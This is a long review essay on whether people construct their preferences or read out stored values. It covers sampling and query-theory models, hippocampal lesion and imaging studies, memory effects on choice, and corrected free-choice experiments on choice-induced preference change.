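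Suppose the woman recalls ten snacks she has eaten lately. If the chocolate tastes better than eight of them and the orange better than six, their taste scores are 8 and 6. After a week of excellent desserts, the ten snacks she remembers might be better, so the chocolate beats only four of them and the orange three. With weights of 0.8 for taste and 0.2 for health, and the same health scores as before, the chocolate's total is 3.6 and the orange's is 4.2. She chooses the orange, although she cares about taste as much as ever and would describe the flavor of both snacks exactly as before.

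Stewart and colleagues tested the idea on money, using payments into people's bank accounts as a stand-in for the amounts that people remember. Small payments are far more common than large ones, so going from £10 to £20 passes many remembered amounts, while going from £1,010 to £1,020 passes hardly any. An extra £10 therefore adds less value to a large sum than to a small one, a pattern that economists usually assume. The result is elegant, but it depends on remembered amounts having a similar distribution to the payments, which the researchers could not check.

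The 2006 theory is more about where values come from than how long a choice takes. In 2018, Takao Noguchi and Stewart published a version that adds a stopping rule. The person compares pairs of options on one attribute at a time, each favorable comparison adds to an option's total, and the person chooses an option once its total is far enough ahead.

### Memories as the samples

Shadlen and Shohamy propose that the samples come from memory, so they also need to explain how a memory becomes evidence. Suppose the woman recalls how many calories the chocolate has. On their account, she assigns a value to what she recalled, and this value moves the running total towards one snack or the other. She keeps recalling things until the total reaches a threshold.

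Shadlen and Shohamy model the process on an experiment with monkeys. Each monkey watched a series of shapes on a screen, and each shape made one of two targets more likely to pay out. One shape might triple even odds in favor of the left target and the next might halve them, leaving 1.5 to 1. Adding the logarithms of these factors is equivalent to multiplying them, so a monkey could choose well by keeping a running sum. Nothing about a shape's appearance indicated left or right, so the monkey had to remember what each one was worth. Shadlen and Shohamy suggest that people do something similar when they look at a snack.

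The comparison is useful, but it has an important limit. A monkey could be right or wrong about a shape's worth because the experimenters had fixed it. No one has done that for the woman's memory of peeling an orange, and if she decides what the memory is worth to her only as she recalls it, she is constructing a value.

A brain could presumably retrieve several memories at once, so recalling them one at a time may not be why choices take time. Shadlen and Shohamy attribute the delay to the next step, when relevant information that could come from many parts of the brain has to reach the few neurons that keep the running total. They compare the route to a narrow pipe that only one source can use at a time. They call their anatomical suggestions speculative, and in 2016 they considered it unknown how far memory retrieval accounts for the time people take to choose between familiar items.

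Retrieving one memory takes an estimated 100 milliseconds or so. In a study by Milosavljevic and colleagues, students chose between two foods in little more than half a second, including the time needed to see the options and make the response. That leaves time for perhaps two or three memories in sequence, far fewer than the long stream of small samples in the drift-diffusion model. With so few samples, the choice would depend heavily on which memories come first. *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* reports that reminding people of a particular earlier trial made the reward they had received on it influence their next choice, as one would expect if the choice depended on a few such memories.

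### Questions in a certain order

Weber and Johnson, who developed query theory with colleagues, propose that people consult their memory by asking themselves a series of questions, usually without noticing. People group these questions by whether the answers favor or count against an option, and the task suggests which group comes first. Someone who has to pick one of three albums starts with what she likes about each, while someone who has to reject one starts with what she dislikes.

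The order matters because recalling some facts makes it temporarily harder to recall competing ones. Psychologists have studied this effect, called interference, for 80 years. An everyday example is failing to remember a new phone number just after hearing the old one.

The order in which someone recalls facts could determine whether they judge something good or bad. For example, a woman knows three good things about oranges and three bad things, all equally important. She recalls all three from whichever group she considers first, and interference then lets her recall only one from the other. If each fact counts for one point, the orange scores +2 when she starts with the good things and −2 when she starts with the bad, even though her memory holds the same six facts.

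Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007) tested the theory on the endowment effect, the tendency of owners to ask more for an object than non-owners would give up to get it. They asked both groups to list their thoughts while deciding what the object was worth to them. Owners listed more thoughts in favor of the object and listed them earlier, and these differences predicted their valuations. When the researchers had people consider the questions in the opposite order, the endowment effect disappeared.

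That last result matters most because a list of thoughts could be a justification that people produce after settling on a price some other way, in which case the thoughts would predict the price without causing it. Changing the order of the thoughts and seeing the price change is better evidence, though people told to begin with an object's faults may also guess what the researchers expect. The economists Ericson and Fuster, reviewing the evidence on the endowment effect, still consider loss aversion the leading explanation, meaning that owners ask for more because giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases. Both explanations could be partly right, since a person who dreads losing a mug has a reason to think first about what is good about it.

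Weber and Johnson argue that surroundings can also determine which answers come to mind. In a supermarket that alternated French and German music, each country's wine sold better on the days its music played, and most customers denied that the music had affected them. Visitors to an online furniture shop more often chose a comfortable couch over a cheaper one if they had first seen a background of clouds, which made them think of comfort. In terms of the snack example, the clouds raised the weight on comfort.

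Findings of this kind should be treated with caution. Weber and Johnson also cite an experiment in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but other laboratories later failed to reproduce it. Query theory relies on interference in memory, which is much better established, and does not depend on these results.

Zhao, Richie and Bhatia (2021), in *Process and Content in Decisions From Memory*, turned query theory into a mathematical model. They asked 2,433 people questions such as whether nuclear power is safe. Each person typed their thoughts one by one until they reached a decision, then rated how strongly each thought had supported one answer or the other, from −3 to 3. Participants listed 13,101 thoughts, about five each.

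In Zhao and colleagues' model, each thought enters a running record of what the person has in mind, which they call the context. The context prompts the next thought and supplies the evidence for the decision. To calculate which thoughts are likely to follow which, the researchers used a language model that represents sentences as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They compared 576 combinations of memory and decision mechanisms on the data.

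The approach makes the samples visible, which no snack experiment does. But typing five sentences about nuclear power takes minutes, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that people would not have strong ready-made answers to. Their data show how people decide when they have little to read out, but are much weaker evidence on whether someone choosing a snack in half a second does anything similar.

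### Two claims that share one word

The word "construction" covers two claims, and people who argue about it often defend one of them with evidence for the other.

The weaker claim, which could be called fixed-stock construction, is that people assemble a value afresh each time, but always from the same materials in the same average proportions. The woman has no stored total for the chocolate, only scores for taste and health, and taste always gets 80% of her attention. Her samples differ from moment to moment, but the chocolate's average lead is 0.2 every day, regardless of what other options she has.

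Her choices and response times on this pair would match those of someone who reads out stored totals of 6.8 and 6.6 with equally large noise, just as Ben's matched Ana's. Offering both people more snacks doesn't tell them apart. With fixed scores and weights, every snack has one total, so her average preferences never go in a circle and never depend on the other options. Telling both people that the chocolate contains less sugar than they thought doesn't help either, because she would raise its health score and so its total, and the other person could also revise the stored total. Their choices therefore don't show which mental process each person uses, though brain recordings might.

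The stronger claim, shifting construction, is that the average itself depends on the occasion, on the options or on earlier choices. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, discuss a formula from 1993 by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson that captures the difference:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

The value of option x in the set of options S is a fixed part, v(x), plus θ times a part that depends on the set. If θ is zero, only the fixed part remains and the person behaves as if she had stored it. Otherwise, the same option is worth different amounts depending on what else is in the set. The formula covers only this effect, but one could add a similar term for the person's mood or for what she chose a minute ago.

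Shifting construction predicts choices that stored values cannot reproduce. On half of her days, the woman thinks mostly about taste, and the weights are 0.8 for taste and 0.2 for health. On the other half she thinks more about health, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Besides the chocolate and the orange, an experimenter offers her crisps, which score 9 for taste and 1 for health, and a banana, which scores 6 and 8. On a taste day the crisps total 7.4 and the banana 6.4, while on a health day the banana totals 6.8 and the crisps 5.8.

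| | Taste day | Health day | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the orange over the chocolate | 45% | 83% | 64% |
| Picks the banana over the crisps | 27% | 73% | 50% |

If an experimenter offers her each pair once, on different days, her choices fit those of a person with stored values who likes the orange about 0.6 points more than the chocolate, even though the difference isn't 0.6 on either kind of day.

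If the experimenter offers both pairs on the same day, the choices are linked. If she picks the orange first, it is probably a health day, and she then picks the banana 57% of the time. If she picks the chocolate first, she then picks the banana only 38% of the time. Someone whose stored values do not change would pick the banana 50% of the time in both cases, because the errors are independent.

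A defender of readout could reply that the woman has stored values for each kind of day and reads out the appropriate set. This would fit the data, but the average evidence would then change from one occasion to the next, which is what shifting construction claims about her choices. She would also need to store a separate set of values for every mood, when two scores per snack and a changing weight would produce the same choices.

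The theories support different claims. Decision field theory is compatible with fixed-stock construction as long as nothing changes how a person divides her attention. Query theory implies shifting construction because the task sets the order of the questions. Decision by sampling also implies shifting construction whenever the comparison items change, as they did after the week of desserts. Shadlen and Shohamy's proposal could support either claim, but they expect the particular comparison to bring up some memories. For example, if two snacks are equally sweet, the woman might think about something other than sweetness.

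Weber and Johnson add a reason to expect earlier questions to affect later choices. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, so measuring a preference, unlike playing a recording, can change it. In consumer studies they describe, people who answered one question about whether they intended to buy a personal computer bought about a third more of them over the following months than people who weren't asked.

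### The objection from lasting tastes

People have lasting tastes. Someone who hated liquorice last year will very probably hate it tomorrow, however the shopkeeper phrases the question, so any theory in which she forms her preference from scratch each time looks implausible.

Simonson, who had helped discover several of the effects behind the construction view, made this objection in 2008. He argued that researchers had drawn sweeping conclusions from unusual tasks that favored the effects they were looking for. He proposed that people also have inherent preferences, stable dispositions that exist before anyone tests them. Some may lie dormant until the right product appears. Simonson thought this had happened to him with a particular pillow. He expected inherent preferences to matter most when people experience the thing they are choosing.

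Kivetz and colleagues largely agreed, and pointed out that the best-known demonstrations of construction depend on stable preferences. An inferior third option can make one of the others look better only to someone who already prefers more quality to less. They suggested that people have lasting leanings towards broad qualities such as sweetness, comfort or speed, and use these to form preferences for particular products as they encounter them. A child who has never tasted chocolate may already be disposed to prefer it to broccoli. They admitted that it is hard to test whether a given choice came from a disposition or from construction. For example, something in the shop might have created Simonson's sudden liking for the pillow.

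Bettman, Luce and Payne replied the same year in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argued that theories of construction had never ruled out stable preferences, and their 1998 article had granted that people have firm preferences for some things. They found the idea of an inherent preference unclear and thought it more useful to study the conditions under which preferences are stable. They also denied that experience settles the matter, because construction can influence both how much people expect to enjoy a thing and how much they actually enjoy it.

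The snack example supports their view that lasting preferences are compatible with construction. If the woman really disliked oranges, so that her taste score for the orange was 1 instead of 6, the chocolate would win by 6.8 to 2.6 on a taste day and by 5.6 to 4.2 on a health day. Her preference for chocolate would last for years even though she constructed it anew each time and her weights kept changing. Lasting tastes therefore count against the idea that people construct values out of nothing, which none of these theories requires, but not against construction with shifting weights.

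But if, as this reply holds, construction can produce both stable and unstable preferences, neither kind is evidence for it, and the construction view becomes as hard to refute as Plott's hypothesis that people discover their preferences through practice. Checking whether a preference lasts will not help much either. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes the research on how long constructed preferences last as mixed, with some reports of them lasting for years.

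Constructivists can avoid this problem by saying in advance which preferences should be unstable. On a taste day, the choice between the chocolate and the orange is close, and so is the choice between two chocolate bars when one is 0.2 points better on both taste and health. On a health day, the orange scores far higher than the chocolate, but the better chocolate bar still leads the other by exactly 0.2. Shifting construction therefore predicts that preferences will change most between options that are good in different ways. If people read out stored totals, equally close pairs should be equally unstable, whatever the options are like.

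People may also do both, retrieving stored values for some choices and constructing new ones for others. *What Are Memories For?* (Biderman, Bakkour and Shohamy) describes someone choosing between falafel and shawarma. If one dish has usually pleased her more, she can retrieve the value she has learnt for each and choose the higher. If she has eaten both many times and likes them equally, those values don't settle the choice, so she has to think about which is more filling or healthier today and construct a new value that breaks the tie. This would explain why people spend longest choosing between options they rate about equally, even though those ratings imply that the choice matters least.

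## Whether memory supplies the evidence that is accumulated

Shadlen and Shohamy proposed that people choose between familiar snacks by sampling their memories. People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, to remember particular events and to link the parts of an experience. If they draw on such memories when they deliberate, the hippocampus should be more active the longer they take to choose, damage to it should make their choices worse, and changing what they remember should change what they pick.

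Researchers have tested all three predictions, and the results mostly support them. It is harder to say whether the results also support the construction view, because someone could consult her memory to look up a value she had already stored.

### Hippocampal activity in slow choices

Bakkour and colleagues ran their snack and dot tasks in a scanner to test how decision time relates to neural activity, which they estimated from changes in blood oxygen. People took longer on both tasks when the options were close, but only the dot task kept showing them new evidence on the screen. A region that supplies evidence from memory should therefore be more active in slow snack choices than in quick ones, and this difference should be smaller in the dot task.

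The researchers used a separate test to find the parts of the brain involved in remembering. Two days before the scan, participants rated how much they liked 100 everyday objects, without knowing that a memory test would follow. In the scanner, they saw these objects mixed with 100 new ones and said which were old. One set of regions was more active when people recognized an old object than when they correctly rejected a new one. In a second set, activity rose with response time more steeply for snacks than for dots. The two sets were largely separate but overlapped in the hippocampus.

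The hippocampus was more active overall in the snack task, perhaps because it was responding to the pictures of food rather than taking part in deliberation. But recognizing a picture should take about the same effort in a quick choice as in a slow one, so it would not explain why activity rose with response time. The result also held when the researchers compared only response times that occurred in both tasks, and when they controlled for how close the options were.

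The hippocampal activity could also come from forming new memories, since someone who looks at a bag of crisps for two seconds can store more about it than someone who looks for one, whereas flickering dots offer little to store. The overlap with the recognition test makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Brain scans also cannot establish whether the activity contributed to the choice. Testing that requires studying people with a damaged hippocampus.

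### Choosing with a damaged hippocampus

Bakkour and colleagues tested six people with severe amnesia and 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal IQ. The patients had lost their memory after a stroke, encephalitis, prolonged seizures or a loss of oxygen to the brain, but their verbal reasoning was largely normal. Each person rated 30 foods from 0 to 10 and then chose one food from each of 210 pairs. The researchers left out any food that a participant could not name.

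The patients judged the dots about as accurately and quickly as the healthy group did. But they took almost twice as long as the healthy group to choose between foods (p = 0.0004), and their choices agreed less with their own ratings (p = 0.0008). They still tended to pick the food they had rated higher, so they were not guessing.

Extra caution does not explain why the patients chose foods more slowly and less consistently, because it would have made their choices more consistent. To account for the trade-off between speed and consistency, the researchers divided each person's share of consistent choices by their average response time. The patients and the healthy group scored about the same on the dots (p = 0.98), but the patients scored much lower on the foods (p = 0.0007).

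Bakkour and colleagues think the patients kept trying to generate evidence, failed, and fell back on a coarse sense of how much they liked each food. The patients' response times partly fit a simple rule in which people sort foods into liked, disliked and middling groups and slow down only when both foods are in the same group. The drift-diffusion model described the healthy group much better than this rule did, and the researchers do not regard the patients' data as firm support for the rule.

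The study had only six patients, and just two had damage restricted to the hippocampus. Three had also lost tissue outside it, and one could not have an MRI scan. The matching results on the dots are also weak evidence by themselves, because a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

The measure also makes a patient with noisy ratings look inconsistent, even if she then chooses perfectly. Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* by not using ratings. The team, which included Elke Weber and Eric Johnson of query theory, tested 31 people with epilepsy and a scarred hippocampus, 30 with epilepsy and damage outside the temporal lobe, and 30 healthy people. Each person chose once between every pair of 20 candy bars and later received a bar she had chosen. As a control task, each also picked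 the larger of two numbers between 1 and 20.

The researchers counted circular choices, such as choosing Rolo over Bounty, Bounty over Mars and Mars over Rolo. Twenty bars make 1,140 groups of three, and someone choosing at random would, on average, choose in a circle in a quarter of them.

| Group | Circles among candy bars | Circles among numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Scarred hippocampus | 6.07% | 0.50% |
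| Epilepsy with damage elsewhere | 3.37% | 1.00% |
| Healthy | 2.75% | 0.14% |

The patients with a scarred hippocampus made an average of about 69 circular choices among candy bars (choosing A over B and B over C, but C over A), against about 31 for the healthy group. A few patients with very many circles raised their group's average, and the medians were closer, at 4.56% and 2.94%. Among the 16 patients whose brain scans the researchers could measure, those with more damage made more circles (a rank correlation of 0.68). The patients also took longer to choose than the other groups, so they were not simply careless.

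People could avoid circles by remembering what they chose earlier in the session, which would put those with poor memories at a disadvantage unrelated to value. Enkavi and colleagues found that circles were more common when the three choices were further apart. But this was equally true of every group, so forgetting earlier choices does not explain the patients' extra circles.

The number task is a poor control, as the researchers acknowledge. Almost nobody makes mistakes about whether 14 is larger than 9, so the patients may have had trouble with difficult choices of any kind. The dot judgments in the smaller study are a better comparison because some of them were very hard.

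Enkavi and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that the hippocampus helps people construct preferences. But to put the number of circles in context, they simulated choices with a random utility model, which adds random error to fixed utilities. On average, the patients made as many circles as simulated people for whom error made up about 30% of the utility they acted on. Noisy readout of fixed values could therefore produce that many circles on its own.

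### Changing what people remember

In *Effective Connectivity between Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Controls Preferential Choices* (2015), Sebastian Gluth and colleagues asked people to choose between snacks they could not see. Participants learned where each of several snacks appeared on a screen, did a distracting task, and then chose between two locations. Afterwards the researchers tested which snacks they could recall. When people remembered only one of the two snacks, they tended to choose it, and rejected it only if they found it very unattractive.

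*Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* (Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues, 2022) reviews this experiment and four later ones from the same group. A control group who could see the snacks while choosing did not favor the ones they later recalled. When participants in the scanner chose the snack they remembered better, activity in the hippocampus was more closely coupled with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that tracks how much people value things.

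Part of the memory bias is sensible. In *Memory Beliefs Drive the Memory Bias on Value-based Decisions*, Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth (2018) replicated the bias in a preregistered study of 64 people. Participants were more likely to remember snacks they liked, so a forgotten snack was probably slightly worse. But the forgotten snacks were only about a tenth of a standard deviation below average, and allowing for this reduced the bias by only about 7%. Dislike of uncertainty seems to matter as well. Kraemer and colleagues report that the bias was weaker when people chose between unpleasant outcomes, and people generally accept uncertainty about losses more readily than about gains.

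The bias is weak evidence on whether people construct values or read out stored ones, because the readout view also predicts that memory should affect these choices. A woman who has forgotten that the crisps are in the top left corner cannot look up her value for crisps, however firmly she has stored it. Kraemer and colleagues themselves explain the bias with a model in which people compare the remembered snack's value with a default value for the forgotten one.

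How memorable foods are seems not to affect choices between them when the foods are in view. In *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions*, 199 people took a recognition test on 138 photographs of food. A slice of pizza was the most memorable and saltine crackers were the least. The researchers expected memorable foods to bring more associations to mind and so to be chosen more often over foods that people liked equally. But 44 other people did not choose them more often, and an experiment with the foods' names gave the same result. This is only weak evidence against memory sampling, because having more memories of pizza should give someone a better estimate of how much she likes it, but not necessarily a higher one.

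Reminders are a more direct way to change the samples. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, 21 people chose repeatedly between two slot machines that won or lost them $5, with odds that changed over time. Each play also showed a picture of a different everyday object. The researchers sometimes interrupted the game to ask whether the person recognized one of these pictures, which had appeared 39 plays earlier on average. If the machine had paid out on that play, people were more likely to choose it next, and if it had lost, the other one. The reminder had about as much effect as a reward received two or three plays earlier.

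A common theory is that people learn in such games by keeping a running average of each machine's value and adjusting it after every result. A question about a picture gives no information about the machines, so it should not affect a running average. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment without reminders, in which 20 people chose between four machines. A model in which people recall a single past result, usually a recent one, fit the choices of all 20 better than a running average did.

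This is the best evidence that people sometimes decide from individual memories. But the machines' payoffs kept changing, and the pictures encouraged people to memorize each play. Someone who has eaten crisps for 20 years may instead have settled on a value for them. A defender of readout could also argue that the reminder made people relive an old result and update their running average with it. The researchers tested a mixed model of this kind, with equivocal results.

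Imagined events can have similar effects. *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025) reports that participants who imagined more pleasant episodes with certain people came to choose those people more often and like them more. Here too, the new preference could be an updated stored value.

### Slow retrieval of a stored value

Suppose that people have one stored value for each snack, that they need the hippocampus to retrieve it, and that each retrieval is slow and slightly inaccurate. The hippocampus would then be more active during longer choices because they involve more retrievals, and amnesia would impair choices between foods but not judgments about dots. This explains the main results of both lesion studies without assuming that deliberation constructs preferences.

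Bakkour and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that people just retrieve a value. Earlier research suggests that simple links between an object and its value do not depend on the hippocampus. It is also unclear why retrieving a value should take longer when the two snacks are almost equally good. The second reason applies only if people look up each value once, since repeated noisy readings do take longer when the values are close.

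The point about the hippocampus is stronger, though it applies best to values that people learn gradually. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* (Zhang and Coppin, 2018) describes an experiment in which people saw each picture of a house or a face just once, paired with an amount of money. They later chose well only if they remembered the pairing, so retrieving a stored value can depend on memory for a single event. But most people have eaten familiar snacks many times, and anyone who argues that people retrieve stored values slowly still has to explain why they would need the hippocampus to retrieve values they have practiced so often.

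Slowness alone also does not fit the patients' results. The table shows what happens in the earlier example of a one-dollar gap if the thresholds stay the same and only the readings change.

| Change in the readings | Probability of choosing the better snack | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.92 s |
| They arrive half as fast | 0.73 | 1.85 s |
| Each has twice the variance | 0.62 | 0.49 s |
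| They arrive a quarter as fast, each with twice the variance | 0.62 | 1.96 s |

If readings arrive half as fast, the drift and the variance per second both halve. Their ratio stays the same, so the person takes twice as long but is just as consistent. If the readings are noisier, the person is less consistent but also quicker, because the noise carries the total to a threshold sooner. The patients were slower and less consistent, so the damage would have to make their readings both slower and noisier, or else change their thresholds as well. This is possible, but it makes the explanation less simple than it first appears.

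Evidence retrieved from the hippocampus can accumulate gradually even when no one is constructing a value. In *Selective Modulation of Evidence Accumulation by Hippocampal Theta Oscillations During Mnemonic Decision‐Making*, Robins, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) studied people judging whether a picture was one they had seen before, one similar to it or a new one, and linked a slow rhythm in the hippocampus to the accumulation of evidence in these judgments.

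A 2025 lesion study, *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing*, is harder to explain by slow retrieval. People with hippocampal damage learned which images won or lost them game points about as well as healthy people did. Both groups also responded similarly to pairs of two good or two bad images, but the patients approached pairs that combined a good image with a bad one more often. If the damage had only made stored values harder to retrieve, the patients should have had some trouble with the other pairs too. They seem to have had difficulty weighing good against bad, which is closer to assembling a value than to retrieving it. However, pairs that are all good or all bad are easier to judge, so noisy retrieval would impair those decisions less.

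The slot-machine reminders are also evidence against slow retrieval, unless reminders update the stored value. People can also evaluate things for which they have no stored value. Zhang and Coppin describe a scanning experiment in which participants chose between unfamiliar combinations such as tea-flavored jelly and pea mousse. Participants had to work out how much they would like each one from what they knew of its ingredients, and the researchers found signs that several memories were active at once in the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This shows that people can construct a value from memories when they have to, but they may not do so for familiar foods such as crisps.

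### Memories as a fixed stock

If people assemble the value of an orange from their memories, this supports only fixed-stock construction unless the mix of memories changes. Suppose a woman has ten memories of oranges, nine pleasant ones worth +1 each and one of a rotten orange worth −4. If each is equally likely to come to mind, her samples will average (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5. The average will be the same tomorrow, whatever snack she compares the orange with, so she will choose as if she had stored the number 0.5.

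Damage to her hippocampus might make these memories harder to reach, and her choices would then become more erratic whether or not the average had ever moved while she was healthy. The lesion studies therefore cannot distinguish a fixed mix of memories from a changing one, even if the slow-retrieval explanation is wrong.

Ramírez-Ruiz and Ebitz (2025), in *Noisy Memory Generates Value in Changing Environments*, simulate agents that sample imperfect records of past rewards and never calculate a value. Their behavior resembles that of agents that do calculate values.

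Related memories also tend to come to mind together. *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* (2025) gives the example of someone who, after thinking about a teapot's nice color, is more likely to think of its shape than that it might drip. Successive samples would then resemble one another, so a single choice could depend heavily on where the person's thoughts began. But if her starting point varies at random, her average over many choices can still stay the same.

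The average changes only if some memories become easier to recall or their value to her changes. If something reminds the woman of the rotten orange, so that it comes to mind half the time, the average falls from 0.5 to −1.5, even though she has learned nothing new about oranges. The slot-machine reminders probably worked in much the same way, which shows that an experimenter can shift the mix of memories that come to mind.

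In the experiments on choices between visible foods, nobody measured which memories people recalled. Bakkour and colleagues say they could not identify which process in the hippocampus guides deliberation. They suggest directing people's thoughts to one quality of a food, such as saltiness, and looking for a corresponding pattern of brain activity. If the same pattern appeared in ordinary choices, and was stronger for some pairs of snacks than for others, it would be evidence that the mix of information people sample depends on which snacks they are comparing.

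Choices may also change what people recall later, without any prompting from an experimenter. In *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* (Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues, 2020), participants repeatedly chose between images they had learned to associate with rewards, but received no rewards for these choices. They later preferred the images they had chosen to others of equal value, and this preference was related to changes in how the hippocampus represented the links between images and rewards.

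## Whether choosing changes value or only reveals it

Since the 1950s, long before the experiments of Luettgau and colleagues, psychologists have claimed that choosing ordinary goods makes people like them more. If so, choosing changes values, and the simplest version of the readout view is wrong. But for more than 50 years, most of the evidence came from a type of experiment that can give the same result even when nobody's values change.

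Jack Brehm published the first of these experiments in 1956. People rated household objects, chose between two of them and then rated the objects again, a design psychologists call the free-choice paradigm. On average, the chosen object's rating rose and the rejected object's rating fell. The growth in the gap between the two ratings is called the spreading of alternatives. For example, if a woman rates a toaster and a lamp 5 each, chooses the toaster, and then rates the toaster 6 and the lamp 4.5, the spreading is 1.5 points.

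They usually explained the result with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uneasy when their actions and beliefs conflict, and that they change their beliefs to remove the conflict. The woman has given up a lamp she liked, so she persuades herself that it wasn't so good. The unease should be greatest when the two objects are almost equally attractive, and researchers did find more spreading after difficult choices.

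### The flaw in the free-choice experiment

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that the free-choice paradigm produces spreading even if preferences never change. The proof assumes only that ratings and choices both reflect preferences to some extent, and that ratings do so imperfectly.

Suppose a woman's true values for snacks average 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and never change. Each time she rates a snack, she reports its true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. She rates the crisps and the pretzels both 5. Their true values still average 5, but each has a variance of (4 × 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so they are probably not equal. Two independent draws from a bell curve differ on average by 1.128 standard deviations, which makes the average difference in true value

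1.128 × √0.8 ≈ 1.0

If she chooses the snack she truly prefers and then rates both again with fresh errors, the chosen snack will lead by about 1.0 point on average. An experimenter will record one point of spreading, but the gap existed before she chose, and errors in her first ratings hid it.

The amount depends on how well her choice reflects her true values:

| How she chooses | Average spreading with fixed values |
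|---|---|
| She always takes the snack she truly prefers | 1.01 |
| She chooses with as much error as she rates | 0.67 |
| She picks at random | 0 |

Chen and Risen's proof covers unequal ratings too. Suppose everyone in a group ranks print A two places above print B, and nobody's preferences change. If they all rank the prints again, A should still lead by two places on average. But the people who would choose A like it more, relative to B, than the people who would choose B. A's lead in the second ranking will therefore average more than two places among those who choose A and less than two among those who choose B. In both groups, the chosen print rises relative to the rejected one.

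The flaw also explains why difficult choices produce more spreading. If the woman rates one snack 7 and another 3, the first is truly better about 99% of the time, so her choice adds almost no information. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated ten people rating 80 items with errors of the same relative size, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. Ratings spread for close pairs but hardly at all for easy ones. When both items were attractive, most of the spreading came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's. Dissonance theory predicts the same patterns, so finding them in an experiment does not support it over fixed preferences.

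Some experimenters included a control group whose members rated everything twice and never chose. This did not help, because nobody knew which item those people would have taken. Researchers typically excluded the choosers who had gone against their own first ratings, about a quarter of the total, and compared the rest with the whole control group. This removed the people whose ratings were most likely to move the other way.

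Choices can mislead in the same way as ratings. In 2007 Egan, Santos and Bloom offered four-year-olds a choice between two stickers that they seemed to like equally, and then a choice between the rejected sticker and a third one. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But Chen and Risen point out that 50% is the wrong comparison. Suppose a child takes sticker A over sticker B and is then offered B or C. Of the six possible orders of preference, three put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only one of those puts B above C. A child whose preferences never change should therefore take B closer to a third of the time.

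### Experiments that remove the flaw

To correct for this, Chen and Risen had the control group choose too, but only after both rankings, so the choice could not have caused any spreading in that group. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice, and each chose between the prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. When students chose after the first ranking but before the second, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. When they chose after both rankings, it gained 1.75. The difference was not significant, and most of the apparent effect of choosing appeared even in students who had not yet chosen.

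Students in that experiment knew they would receive only one of the many prints they picked, so they may not have cared much about any one choice. In a second experiment, 100 students each made a single choice and expected to keep the print. Spreading was 1.94 places for those who chose between the two rankings and 0.94 for those who chose after both (p = 0.06). Choosing may have accounted for about half of the spreading in the first group, though Chen and Risen note that drifting preferences might also explain the difference.

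A brain-imaging study by Izuma and colleagues, *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010), used the same kind of control. It reports that choosing changed people's ratings and the activity in their striatum, a region that responds to reward, and describes this as strong evidence. Izuma and Murayama later acknowledged that the effect on ratings was significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance.

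Another remedy is to make the choice uninformative, as in the last row of the table above. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do decisions shape preference*, told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense strings, so the choices could not reflect any preference. People still rated the destinations they believed they had chosen more highly than before, but their ratings did not change this way when a computer chose for them.

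The effect of blind choice was small. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2020) put it at about 0.07 on the rating scale, compared with 0.38 in ordinary free-choice experiments by the same group and 0.11 when people chose after both ratings. People cannot weigh up two destinations they cannot see, so any change in their ratings after a blind choice must come from believing they have chosen. That supports dissonance or something like it, but it is little evidence about whether deliberation constructs values.

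In a choice-blindness experiment, people might choose between two faces, which the experimenter then secretly swaps. Some people then believe they chose the face they had rejected. Izuma and Murayama include work of this kind by Johansson and colleagues among the well-designed studies that found a real change in preferences. The change may not last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports an experiment in Singapore that reproduced choice blindness, but two weeks later people rated swapped and unswapped faces as equally attractive.

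A team led by Alós-Ferrer tried to avoid direct comparisons between two items, a and b, that a person had rated equally. They paired a with something she had rated higher and b with something she had rated lower, so she would usually reject a in one choice and choose b in the other. Excluding pairs in which she chose unexpectedly would bring the flaw back, because the remaining choices would again carry information about her true values. But the team also found a change when they kept every pair. Izuma and Murayama accept that result as valid, although it cannot show how large the change is, because the analysis counts some rejected items as chosen and some chosen items as rejected.

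Izuma and Murayama estimated the effect of choosing at 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), but had only four properly controlled studies to work with. An earlier review of conventional experiments had put it at 0.61. The best current estimate comes from *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), in which Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). They got this result with several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that publication bias could explain it.

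With an effect of that size, the average person who has chosen shows more spreading than about 66% of comparable people who have not. But the studies averaged only about 51 participants, and tests for publication bias can miss moderate selective reporting, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

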